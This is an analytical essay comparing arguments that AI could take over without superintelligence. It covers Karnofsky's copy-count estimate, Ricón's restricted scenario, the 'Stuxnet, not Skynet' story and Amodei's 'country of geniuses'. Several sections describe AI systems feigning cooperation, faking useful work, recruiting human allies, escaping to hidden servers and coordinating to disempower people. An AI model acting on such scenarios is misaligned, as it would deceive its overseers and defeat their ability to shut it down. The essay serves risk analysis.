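# Arguing for AI takeover risk without assuming superintelligence

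## The claim, and the stronger claim it replaces

Arguments that advanced AI could end human control of the world usually assume a machine that is far cleverer than any person, improves itself at growing speed, and invents new kinds of weapons. Fewer writers argue for the same danger assuming only that AI would have roughly the abilities of a skilled person working at a computer and that a great many copies would exist. They conclude that these systems could still overpower humanity if they worked together to do so. The premises of this weak-assumption argument may be enough to support its conclusion, and they may also persuade people who find the stronger ones implausible.

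Here, a takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans, acting together, cannot reverse. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the blunter word "defeat" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he excludes subtler harms such as manipulating people or leaving them less informed. His essay also gives the usual picture of human-level AI, a system with no body that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. Building such a system would be extraordinary, so assuming it is modest only compared with stronger assumptions such as superintelligence.

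The main alternative is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many writers expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one come sooner. A company that only uses AI to write software somewhat faster has not started this process.

Molecular nanotechnology, the other recurring ingredient, refers to hypothetical machines that build things, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* traces the concept to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and distinguishes it from existing laboratory nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes and structures folded from DNA, which nobody can program to manufacture large objects. Notes from a conversation with Drexler (Open Philanthropy, 2015) describe arrays of tiny devices that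 would guide reactive molecules into place, turning cheap chemical feedstock into a very wide range of products.

### The step that the weak-assumption argument is about

The usual case for worrying about AI takeover has four steps: people build AI of the relevant kind, its aims conflict with human ones, it could win if it acted on those aims, and nobody stops it.

Writers divide the steps in different ways, but they tend to keep the third one separate. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument for existential risk, starts from the assumption that superhuman AI is built. The first two parts of her outline are that the systems will pursue goals and that those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Ability comes in only in the third part, which is that badly motivated systems, on a scale likely to occur,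 could take control of the future from humans. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology of the best-known book on the subject, makes much the same division. Its "Superpower" premise is that an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of all the earth's resources, including humans. The theses about which goals an AI would have are separate.

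The weak-assumption argument concerns only this third step, the capability premise. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers how the fight would go. He explicitly leaves the question of whether AI systems would want to do this for other essays. He still thinks the premise should alarm people by itself, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried". Once one of them exists, he would put the burden of proof on those who call it safe.

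Besides a motive, he also supposes that the AI systems cooperate with one another against the people who run them, across companies and countries. That is a large assumption for human-level AI, because a single system of ordinary ability is about as dangerous as a single person. Someone can therefore fully accept the capability premise and still think takeover unlikely, either because the systems would not want it or because they would not act together.

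The strength of the assumptions in the third step also affects the fourth. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a lead so large that no one can oppose it. Any attempt to stop such an AI fails, and an AI that lacks the advantage can hide its intentions until it has gained it. For a machine that planned far better than its overseers, then, the fourth step would nearly follow from the third. It follows less easily for human-level systems, because people might catch some of them early, and catching them would do some good. So a writer who weakens the third premise has to give more support for the fourth, which is easy to miss when the modest version is presented as the same argument with fewer assumptions.

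### Bostrom's superpowers

The argument that the weak version replaces is a strong-assumption argument for the capability premise, meaning one that relies on superintelligence, new physical technology or recursive self-improvement. Bostrom's draws on all of them. His sixth chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, gives their names and purposes, and Karnofsky restates them in plain words. Put together, the two accounts come to this:

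| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Do its own research on building better AI, and gain its other abilities that way |
| Strategizing | Make better plans than humans can imagine, and avoid any attempt at takeover that humans might detect and stop |
| Social manipulation | Work on human psychology to win support and escape control |
| Hacking | Break into software across the world, and steal money, hardware and infrastructure |
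| Technology research | Develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build and strong enough to overpower human militaries |
| Economic productivity | Generate vast wealth to spend on the takeover |

According to the reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could hack, plan and invent better than everybody else combined would obviously win, so the list of superpowers alone does little to establish the risk of takeover. The argument depends mainly on the claim that some AI would come to have these abilities, and Bostrom supports that claim mostly by appealing to recursive self-improvement. The chapter's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its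 own improvement, which sets off an intelligence explosion, and it perhaps gains any superpowers it still lacks. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, possibly killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

The same chapter contains a much lower threshold that gets less attention. Bostrom asks what abilities a "wise singleton", an internally coordinated agent with no opponents, would need to take over much of the accessible universe, and he concludes that present human intelligence would be enough. The superpowers matter because a real AI would have opponents. On this reading, the weak-assumption argument has AIs deal with those opponents through numbers and coordination, whereas Bostrom relies on intellect.

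Readers who accept the chain of reasoning up to the intelligence explosion usually accept the rest. Karnofsky expects many of his readers to find the case convincing, and tells them they can skip his alternative. But a reader who doubts the second phase has no reason left to believe the third or fourth, and people have doubted it on several grounds. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom's argument relies on the claim that a small increase in brain size gave humans mastery over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He wondered whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have larger brains but have not conquered mice.

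Some readers stop less because of any premise than because of how the story sounds. In an excerpt in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom says that the plans of a real superintelligence "would very likely work", unlike those in films, which humans think up. That may be right, but it gives a doubtful reader no plan to examine. When writers do fill in a plan, it tends to involve exotic technology, and critics attack the details. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects two reactions to "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, has used as an example. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, listed them among the things that gave the subject an air of "unreality" for him. Émile Torres, a hostile critic, called the idea "patently ridiculous"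 and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether. Torres's inference is sound only if the case for AI risk depends on these machines, and not if they are one illustration among many.

### leplen's objection to nanotechnology

leplen's *For FAI* (2013) had made almost that point a decade earlier on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members were unusually worried about AI. "FAI" stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are safe for humanity. leplen, a pseudonymous writer finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, was fully convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the earth, but objected to other forum members' use of molecular nanotechnology as the standard explanation of how it would do so.

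First, leplen doubted the technology. Moving individual atoms means pushing them over large energy barriers, and the Schrödinger equation, which governs how atoms bind, becomes very hard to solve as particles are added. leplen compared the task to shaking a large bin of lego while blindfolded until a chosen structure comes out. leplen did not claim that such machines were impossible, only that a lack of intelligence might not be the obstacle to building them. Experts had not settled the question either. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler accused Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, of "false claims of impossibility". One commenter under leplen's post, who had tried to make a career in the field, thought that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went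 well beyond anything Drexler had said.

leplen then argued that the technology was irrelevant anyway. An AI could use "time tested methods such as manipulating humans, rigging elections, making friends, killing its enemies", and would need to be only marginally more clever and motivated than a typical human leader. If that is so, nanotechnology adds nothing to the conclusion and brings all its own difficulties with it.

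From there the post makes two complaints, which are separate although leplen runs them together. One is about probability. LessWrong's phrase for it is "burdensome details": each specific detail added to a story makes the story less likely to be true, even while it makes the story feel more convincing. For a takeover that involves nanotechnology, the rule is

P(takeover and nanotechnology) = P(takeover) × P(nanotechnology, given takeover) ≤ P(takeover).

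Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover by any means at 10 percent, and thinks that half of all takeovers would involve nanotechnology. The story with nanotechnology in it then has a probability of 5 percent. (The figures are invented; leplen gave none, beyond judging that programmable self-copying machines were less probable than human-level or superhuman AI.)

Several commenters replied that nobody had meant the claim as a conjunction. Nanotechnology stood for "this or something similarly powerful", and a list of alternatives is at least as probable as any item on it. This is logically correct if the alternatives are real possibilities. One commenter called nanotechnology a "lower bound on what an AI can do", so the phrase first appeared in this exchange in defence of exotic technology, as a minimum for the power of an AI's inventions. Another extended the argument to a whole class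 of impossible-sounding ideas, saying that one of them would surely work, and a sceptic compared this to financial advice to buy many lottery tickets.

leplen's other complaint was that the story sounds like science fiction. Someone who meets the chain from smart computer to nanobots without prior goodwill will dismiss the whole subject, leplen wrote, and physicists, whom the movement presumably wanted to attract, are especially likely to do so. This complaint would stand even if nanotechnology were certain to work, since it concerns what an audience believes before the argument starts. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by pointing to Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*. leplen answered that the point might be settled in his mind but was not settled in the minds of his audience, and that it was best to meet people where they are. Later in the discussion on *For FAI*, leplen regretted that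 the thread had turned to whether nanotechnology was feasible, when the question had been whether it was a good way to talk about friendly AI.

Leplen's follow-up, *How probable is molecular nanotech*, discussed feasibility soon afterwards. In it, leplen was much more comfortable claiming that "An AI may be able to devise novel solutions for coupled differential equations" than that "An AI will get nanotechnology", because the first claim allowed tighter limits on what to expect. Both posts show a preference for smaller claims that can be checked.

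The evidence about persuasion was thin. leplen reported one person's reaction, allowed that it might be "just me", and asked readers to treat the post as weak evidence about a single example. A commenter predicted the opposite effect, because nanotechnology makes it easy to picture how a program could do without humans and so answers the common objection that a computer will always need us. Another objected that advocates who choose premises by their appeal are no longer asking which premises are true. That commenter also saw a practical risk. Dropping nanotechnology does no harm if the same precautions suit an AI with or without it. But if the precautions differ, people recruited with the modest story may later oppose the measures that the stronger one calls for.

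leplen's own remedy went only part of the way. It removed nanotechnology and kept an AI that would out-plan human opponents as chess programs beat human players. Karnofsky's human-level systems do without that advantage too, and people disagree about what is then left. There is a dispute over what the modest version proves, because showing that AI could win with ordinary abilities is some distance from showing that it probably will. There is a dispute over honesty, since a writer can defend the modest claim before sceptics and go on reasoning from the strong one everywhere else. And nobody on the 2013 thread could do more than guess whether a reader who balks at nanobots will find a vast, hostile and well-organised population of remote workers any easier to believe in.

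## The case built on modest abilities

Karnofsky's 2022 essay opened a series on the danger from AI systems that have aims of their own. He had noticed that many people could see how humans might misuse AI but found the thought of AI itself going to war with humans "comical and wild". He expected to talk past these people until he had settled whether AI could win such a war, so he starts by assuming that the AIs are hostile and cooperate with each other.

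In the Cold Takes essay he gets from there to defeat in five steps:

1. Training an AI system costs far more than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system therefore has enough computing power to run a very large number of copies.
2. The copies can do paid work, and the money buys or rents more hardware. The population could quickly reach billions.
3. Some copies do research on using computing power more efficiently, so the same hardware holds more of them. The extra copies do more of the same research, and the number could grow explosively.
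4. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader. Together they could have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.
5. A population of roughly human size, with human-like skills and the aim of disempowering humanity, is "a civilization-level problem".

The argument relies mostly on the number of AI copies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about that planet, and the comparison doesn't require its inhabitants to be cleverer than we are. The third step comes close to recursive self-improvement, since AI makes AI cheaper to run. This increases the number of workers without making any of them smarter, though critics doubt that they would stay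 at human level for long.

He believes, based on history, that few things could end civilisation. Civilisation has lasted thousands of years, so natural events that could end it must be rare, and it has survived world wars and great changes in how people live without seeming close to collapse. One of the few threats he can name is something with our own basic abilities that could outnumber us and have more resources than we do.

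Karnofsky later defended the assumption of human-level skill in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. He reviewed tests that AI systems had failed and then quickly passed, and concluded that if a human expert can do a well-defined task digitally, the odds are good that an AI may manage it too in the coming years. The article supports this premise of the 2022 argument but does not argue for takeover risk.

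### The copy count

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes from two numbers. He bases both on a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses "biological anchors", such as the computing power of the brain, to estimate what it would take to build AI that transforms the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

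copy-years = training FLOP ÷ (running FLOP per second × seconds in a year) = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years of running time. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could then run about 320 million copies, and if it took three months, well over a billion.

He says this number is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion.

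Karnofsky chose his inputs to fit an early arrival. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. He assumes that training takes about ten times the compute her report expected to be available in 2036, which is near the 30th percentile of what she thought such a system might need under one of her anchors. He notes that her central estimates would give a larger population. He also assumes that one enormous training run produces one system, a picture Cotra used only to set bounds.

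Some readers asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run the AI afterwards. Karnofsky answered that whoever had funded a speculative project would probably find at least as much money to run it once it worked, and that computing power would also keep getting cheaper.

### The same sum with figures from 2025 and 2026

When Karnofsky wrote, no existing system could be used to estimate how much computing a digital worker would need. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) based their estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, on real products instead of brains. They compared the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, with a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation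 that measures AI abilities, GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. Each token takes between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP.

Rerunning Karnofsky's calculation also requires the size of the training run, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-5. For the table below, we assume 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, and the result is proportional to that guess. We also assume 300 billion FLOP per token and copies that work every day of the year. Karnofsky's copies run around the clock, so we count each as three people working eight-hour shifts.

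| | Karnofsky's system for 2036 | 2025 figures, at human thinking speed | 2025 figures, at the rates on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run (FLOP) | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| One eight-hour workday (FLOP) | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Full-time workers for one year | about 950 million | about 19 million | about 600,000 to 6 million |

Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run an AI has held up rather well. At the high end of the METR rates, a day of work takes almost as much computation as he assumed. Most of the difference in the number of copies comes from the training run, which is 2,000 times smaller than the one he imagined for 2036. He said that a later arrival would only make the numbers larger, so the sooner human-level AI comes, the fewer copies its makers can run on the day it is ready.

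Counting chips gives a check that doesn't depend on a guess about training. Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and uses about 44 percent of that capacity to serve users. They estimate that this share alone could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Switching the remaining chips from training and experiments to running copies would add about 9 million more. In the newsletter article *Compute as People*, Milkweed started from prices and estimated that half an hour on an H100 matches an hour of expert labour. At that rate, the chips that serve OpenAI's users would do the work of about 3 million people.

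These estimates don't show that GPT-5 could have replaced millions of employees, because both cover only the tasks that models can already do. The Epoch researchers warn against reading theirs as a forecast of lost jobs. But if a human-level system had GPT-5's running costs, the hardware could probably run a few million to perhaps twenty million human-level workers. That is more than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer, but well under one percent of the world's working-age population, and far short of the rival population that Karnofsky's last step requires.

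The number could then rise quickly. In a September 2026 report, whose main result appears on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If human-level work became cheaper at the same rate, a developer that spent the same money a year later would get some 90 million digital workers instead of 7 million. That is a big assumption, since the researchers measured prices on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects that the machines used to train a powerful system around 2027 could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would match 10 million people,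 and a few million at 100 times would match hundreds of millions, the range Karnofsky started with.

Developers have also found that models do better when they use more computation on each answer, which pushes down the number of copies a developer can run. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a paper for the research group Forethought, that this could reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If a developer reaches human level by using 100 times as much computation on each task, it can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, which would cut the estimate of 7 million to 70,000. Safety writers call the stock of copies that a developer could launch at once a "deployment overhang", and a 2025 post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, discusses Karnofsky's scenario under that name.

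So the starting population is uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand, and most current estimates are well below Karnofsky's. His conclusion can still hold, but it depends more on the middle of the argument, where the copies earn money and acquire hardware. That takes time, and for much of it people still own the machines.

### Hiding from the off switch

AI copies that exist only on servers are vulnerable because someone can unplug the servers. Karnofsky addresses this in an appendix he calls "necessarily speculative".

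He begins with a world in which companies run huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable. The systems are hostile but mostly behave. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids doomed, isolated attacks until it sees a chance to rise together. Now and then someone catches an AI stealing or lying, but people keep using AI. If the systems revealed their hostility too early, people could attack or shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers. So before they act, the systems need at least one "AI headquarters", which is property they control where they can safely run servers, do research and build military equipment.

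Karnofsky suggests several ways the AI copies could get a headquarters. They might win over human allies through deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment later, and the allies would hold the property in their own names. They might stay where they are and fake useful work while using a company's machines for their own ends. Where AI already operates drones and other military equipment, it might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough allies and destructive power, outsiders would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. AI systems elsewhere could then join in, and people who shut them down would lose the use of their own servers and robots.

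Karnofsky also considers a more cautious world that runs very few human-level systems, which he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone with enough spare computing power could run many AIs, so a single escaped copy could quietly multiply behind what looks like an ordinary trading business. Karnofsky thinks this world may be the more dangerous one, because an escaped copy would have little competition for server space.

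Neither story requires an ability that no human has. Spies, fraudsters and companies already do most of these things. The hard part is secrecy, which a very large population of copies would have to maintain throughout the build-up. Karnofsky makes this easier for the copies by supposing that the AI systems people use for defence are part of the plan.

His replies to objections rely heavily on the same supposition. He answers the worry that AIs have no bodies by saying that they could recruit people, operate robots remotely and earn money. Skeptics reply that such an AI would still depend on human supply chains. He answers the objection that no one system can dominate when many companies and governments have AI by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, provided that AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to cooperate against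 us. This answer is fair given the essay's assumptions, but it repeats them without giving a doubter a reason to accept them. His only remark on how AIs would coordinate is that they could, for example, open email accounts and write to each other. When readers pressed him on why they would want to, he said there was no clear answer, but he thought it at least reasonably likely that systems developed by very similar processes would share goals or find it easier to work with each other than with humans.

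Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time. He points out that civil wars and revolutions also give warning, yet people still go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly when they see a chance to succeed. The comparison is imperfect, because a civil war divides people who want different things, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover. People who saw a takeover coming would therefore have strong reasons to unite against it. They might still fail to do so, since humanity's record of uniting against shared threats is mixed.

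Another objection is that AI systems might deserve to win, or at least have rights. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected such rights, but he does not expect one from AIs that could defeat us entirely, because they would run the world by whatever goals they happened to have.

### Ricón's restricted scenario

José Luis Ricón had much the same scenario in mind but took a different route to it in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an August 2022 essay on his blog, Nintil. He thought that writers on AI risk had worked hard on whether people will build such systems and whether the systems will have bad goals, but had mostly asserted that the systems would win. When they did explain how, they tended to invoke advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. He found these hard to reason about because he kept suspecting that they would run into physical limits. He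 quotes leplen's complaint about nanotechnology as something that he and many others think when they read such scenarios.

So he removed the doubtful abilities and looked at what was left. The essay supposes that pessimists about technology are right:

- Nanotechnology can do nothing beyond what biology already does.
- No scientific discovery remains that would radically empower an AI. Its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers.
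- The AI can manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist.
- It cannot improve itself in a runaway loop. It can get somewhat better, and it gains from more hardware and data, but it starts out close to the best that anyone can build.

He keeps three advantages that computers plausibly have: speed, perfect memory that starts with all public data, and the ability to work out plans too complex for people to devise in a reasonable time. He also supposes that safety research has failed and that the system's goal is to make the earth uninhabitable. Assuming this goal lets him skip the usual discussion of how a harmless goal might turn harmful and study only the contest itself.

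He works this way because he thinks "one should only deploy the minimal set of premises required to establish" a conclusion. He admits that stronger premises would yield more danger, since the risk from an AI without the exotic abilities is strictly smaller than the risk from one that has them. He recommends making the smaller case first, and only then adding the speculative material for readers who want to go further. He also gives a practical reason. Forming an opinion on nanotechnology means reading difficult books, and most people would rather go on thinking that AI risk is fake than read *Nanosystems*.

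Ricón says that a company like Google falls short of perfect efficiency because each employee can do only a few kinds of work, nobody can hold all the company's code in mind, people must meet to share what they know, and staff leave. He then imagines that everyone at the company could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked, and think 100 times faster than an ordinary person. Ricón thinks this "Google Borg" could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time". He presents these abilities as enough to make AI dangerous and doesn't claim that AI would stop there.

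Google had over 100,000 employees, and 100,000 people who think 100 times faster do about as much thinking as 10 million ordinary people. By the estimates above, OpenAI's hardware could support close to that many digital workers in 2025. The members of Ricón's company would also never have to explain anything to each other. In a year the company would do a century of planning, and Ricón challenges doubters to name a contest they could win against it after the same year of preparation.

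His scenarios need a society that rents computing power to near-strangers and conducts much of its life online, where an AI can pass for a person. He accepts that an AI in a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one sent back to seventeenth-century London would not get far either. The scenarios start from things that criminals and companies already do. The AI gets money through fraud, hacking or ordinary online business, hires people who do not know what they are working for, and slowly builds up physical means of its own. Other scenarios involve attacks on military organisations or key people. No step is beyond human understanding, but he thinks the AI has the upper hand because it can quickly devise many complicated plans.

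Ricón also lists things that such a system could not do. He rejects the idea that an AI would always find a way that we cannot imagine, because we know roughly what the laws of physics allow. He doubts that any amount of intelligence could start a civil war through a chain of apparently trivial events, because the social world is too noisy to predict that far ahead. In his view, Hitler drew on anger that already existed in Germany, and no speaker could have persuaded the country to care only about paperclips. Ricón does not expect an advanced system to spread across home computers either, because it would be too big for them. It would stay in large data centres, where defenders could find it. Carl Shulman, who reviewed the essay, thought that spreading the computation over many sites was more practical than that, and Ricón partly conceded the point. Ricón also offered $1,000 to anyone who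 could convince him that superhuman manipulation is possible, so he excluded that ability because he doubts it, and not only for convenience.

Because an AI with these limits would have to win by ordinary means, Ricón argues that ordinary defences would make it less likely to succeed, a conclusion that the stronger scenarios discourage. He wants more work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and cooperation between the owners of large computing centres. Ivan Vendrov, another reviewer, objected that this was like making self-driving cars safer by building taller highway barriers. Ricón agreed that making one system safe is easier than adapting the whole world to an unsafe one, but thought that bad actors left little choice but to adapt.

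Ricón's scenario relies on less advanced technology than most and makes minimal assumptions about physics and biology, but it requires a quite capable AI. He defines the system as having a picture of the world "vastly more accurate than that of a human", at least about competition for resources, and assumes it can plan better than people. This makes it well above Karnofsky's remote worker in ability.

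He says as much when he discusses Karnofsky directly. He agrees with the essence of the argument but thinks it less probable, and the idea of a vast population does not persuade him. He also thinks the copy count is wrong because it is based only on arithmetic capacity and leaves out memory. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer must hold the whole model in its chips' memory. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 1,024 chips. He calculates that those chips have enough arithmetic capacity to run 125,000 copies. (His own inputs give nearer 86,000, which does not affect the point.) But the chips had up to 32 gigabytes of memory each and GPT-3 needs 350, so only about 90 copies would fit. Even after multiplying this by 100 to allow for future improvements, he gets a number in the thousands.

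The objection is right about memory but mistaken about what counts as a worker. One loaded copy of a model can serve many conversations at once, and each could be a worker with its own task. Only the notes on each conversation take up extra memory. The 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers rests partly on how many messages ChatGPT sends in a day, so it already reflects what chips achieve in practice. Memory does slow long tasks, as the Epoch researchers note, and a scheming AI would have long tasks. Ricón is therefore right that several hundred million is too high for today's hardware, but a figure in the thousands is much too low.

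He thinks the number of AIs hardly matters. He would replace the phrase about population in Karnofsky's conclusion with one about speed, memory and planning. A single "cleverly arranged pile of compute" with at least human-level intelligence is enough to worry him.

### Ordinary weapons, extraordinary planners

A third version of the argument has the slogan "Stuxnet, not Skynet". Skynet is the AI that wages open war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet is a real computer worm, found in 2010, that made Iranian uranium centrifuges tear themselves apart while it showed the technicians false readings. This version was written in 2023 to answer sceptics who saw no plausible way for a computer program to end the human race. Its author thinks replies involving nanotechnology are probably wrong, since improved versions of drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots would be enough.

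The author uses historical comparisons. The conquistadors had gunpowder, steel and resistance to disease, and they beat the Aztecs through sieges, battles and other normal events. Humans have killed most of the world's chimpanzees in about a century, largely by destroying forest and without trying to exterminate them. The author considers lopsided conflicts boring and expects a defeat by AI to be boring too.

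In the story, an AI that advises a company quietly gains influence over the company and then over its competitors' systems. It offers every rival a stream of useful advances, and each hands over a little more control because the others are doing the same. Once machines run the economy, humans have already lost and are easy to kill. The author stresses that this does not require rapid progress and could take 20 years. The takeover depends on people competing when they ought to cooperate, and on the AI continuing to tell them convincing lies.

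This story drops the exotic technology and the speed but still assumes "a vastly superhuman AI system soon", and the author acknowledges that how we get there is uncertain. Readers who balked at nanobots may find it easier to follow, but it doesn't help those who balked at superintelligence. The Aztec comparison also gives it limited support. The Spanish were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the example better supports Karnofsky's claim that modest advantages can win a war.

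### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, the most prominent recent warning from within an AI company, at first looks like a clear case of the modest strategy. Amodei blames some earlier advocates for "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", which he thinks helped provoke a political backlash, and he wants a sober, fact-based discussion. He believes AI may turn out dangerous because it is intelligent, acts on its own and is hard to control, and he writes, "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens".

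Amodei then defines the AI that worries him, and its abilities are far from modest. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, with more skill than the most capable humans, and it can work for days or weeks without supervision. Amodei describes millions of fast copies of it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. If such a country chose to take over the world, he thinks it would have "a fairly good shot". The best objection he finds is that it would have no physical body. He replies, much as Karnofsky did, that it could control existing robots and speed up the design of new ones. He spends two paragraphs on whether the country could take over, then turns to whether it would choose to.

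Each of these geniuses would be a superintelligence, or very nearly one. Amodei's argument does not depend on nanotechnology. He describes AI that speeds up the building of better AI to argue that powerful systems could come soon, but his takeover argument does not rely on it. Calling the geniuses a "country" also implies that they would act together. Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming cooperation between copies. Amodei allows that the geniuses might have all sorts of motives, yet when he asks whether they could win, he writes about what the country would choose, as though it had a single will.

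The essay only partly argues from modest abilities. It assumes modest means and makes modest claims about likelihood, since Amodei denies that a takeover is inevitable or even probable from first principles, but it assumes a highly intelligent AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries more than Amodei does, still found it too cautious. In *On the adolescence of technology*, he agreed that such an AI could take over if it tried, but called the essay "myopic in only dealing with modest capability gains", because Amodei writes as if progress would mostly stop once AI reached that level.

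### What each version assumes

In the table, "drops" covers what the author does without in arguing that AI could win, whether or not he believes in it.

| Author | Drops | Keeps | Stipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, on Cold Takes | Superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology | The skills of a capable remote worker; a huge and growing number of copies | Hostility; cooperation between AI systems across companies and countries |
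| Ricón, on Nintil | Nanotechnology beyond biology, runaway self-improvement, manipulation beyond the best con artist, radical new science | Thinking 100 times faster than a person, perfect memory, planning beyond human ability | A destructive goal; failed safety research; a connected society with computing power for hire |
| "Stuxnet, not Skynet" | Exotic weapons and rapid progress | Vastly superhuman intelligence, above all in strategy | Hostility; early arrival of such an AI; people who go on competing with each other |
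| Amodei | Nanotechnology, any specific story of the takeover, the claim that AI must seek power | Ability above the best humans in most fields; millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | That the "country" chooses to take over and acts as one |

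## What kind of lower bound it gives

Writers who don't assume superintelligence or nanotechnology tend to present their case as conservative. They reason that if AI could take over with ordinary abilities, the real danger must be at least that great. Readers can check this only if they know which quantity the writers mean, and people in the debate have used "lower bound" for several. The LessWrong commenter of 2013 meant a minimum for the power of an AI's inventions. Ricón, on Nintil, uses the phrase for the mix of abilities that makes a system dangerous, and he quotes Yudkowsky using it for a story about nanotechnology.

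"Lower bound" could refer to the ability that suffices for a takeover, the methods a stronger AI would use, the severity of the outcome, or the probability of a takeover. The weak-assumption argument is most useful for ability, slightly useful for methods, and almost useless for severity. It also gives a lower bound on probability, but that bound can be very low.

### Ability and methods

Suppose Karnofsky is right that human-level AI could defeat humanity. Then the least ability that suffices for a takeover, c*, is no higher than human level, h:

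c* ≤ h.

Strictly, this is an upper bound on the ability a takeover requires. People call it a lower bound because the ability is low, but the name can mislead. It doesn't follow that a takeover needs at least human-level AI. An AI that was worse than people at most things but very good at hacking might also be enough. Ricón's definition allows this, since his system may be unable to write poetry or make bagels as long as it has the abilities that matter in a contest over resources.

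Karnofsky's argument also relies on there being many AIs, not only on their ability. Grace argues that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation, and much less to individual intellect. An average person today can get goods that a Stone Age genius could not have obtained with a lifetime's effort. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the exceptionally clever mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace infers that an AI won't achieve what a society does unless it operates on the scale of a society.

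If she is right, Karnofsky was wise to base his argument on the number of AIs, but his threshold then requires both human-level ability and an AI population that rivals ours. The hardware of 2025 would not be enough to run that many.

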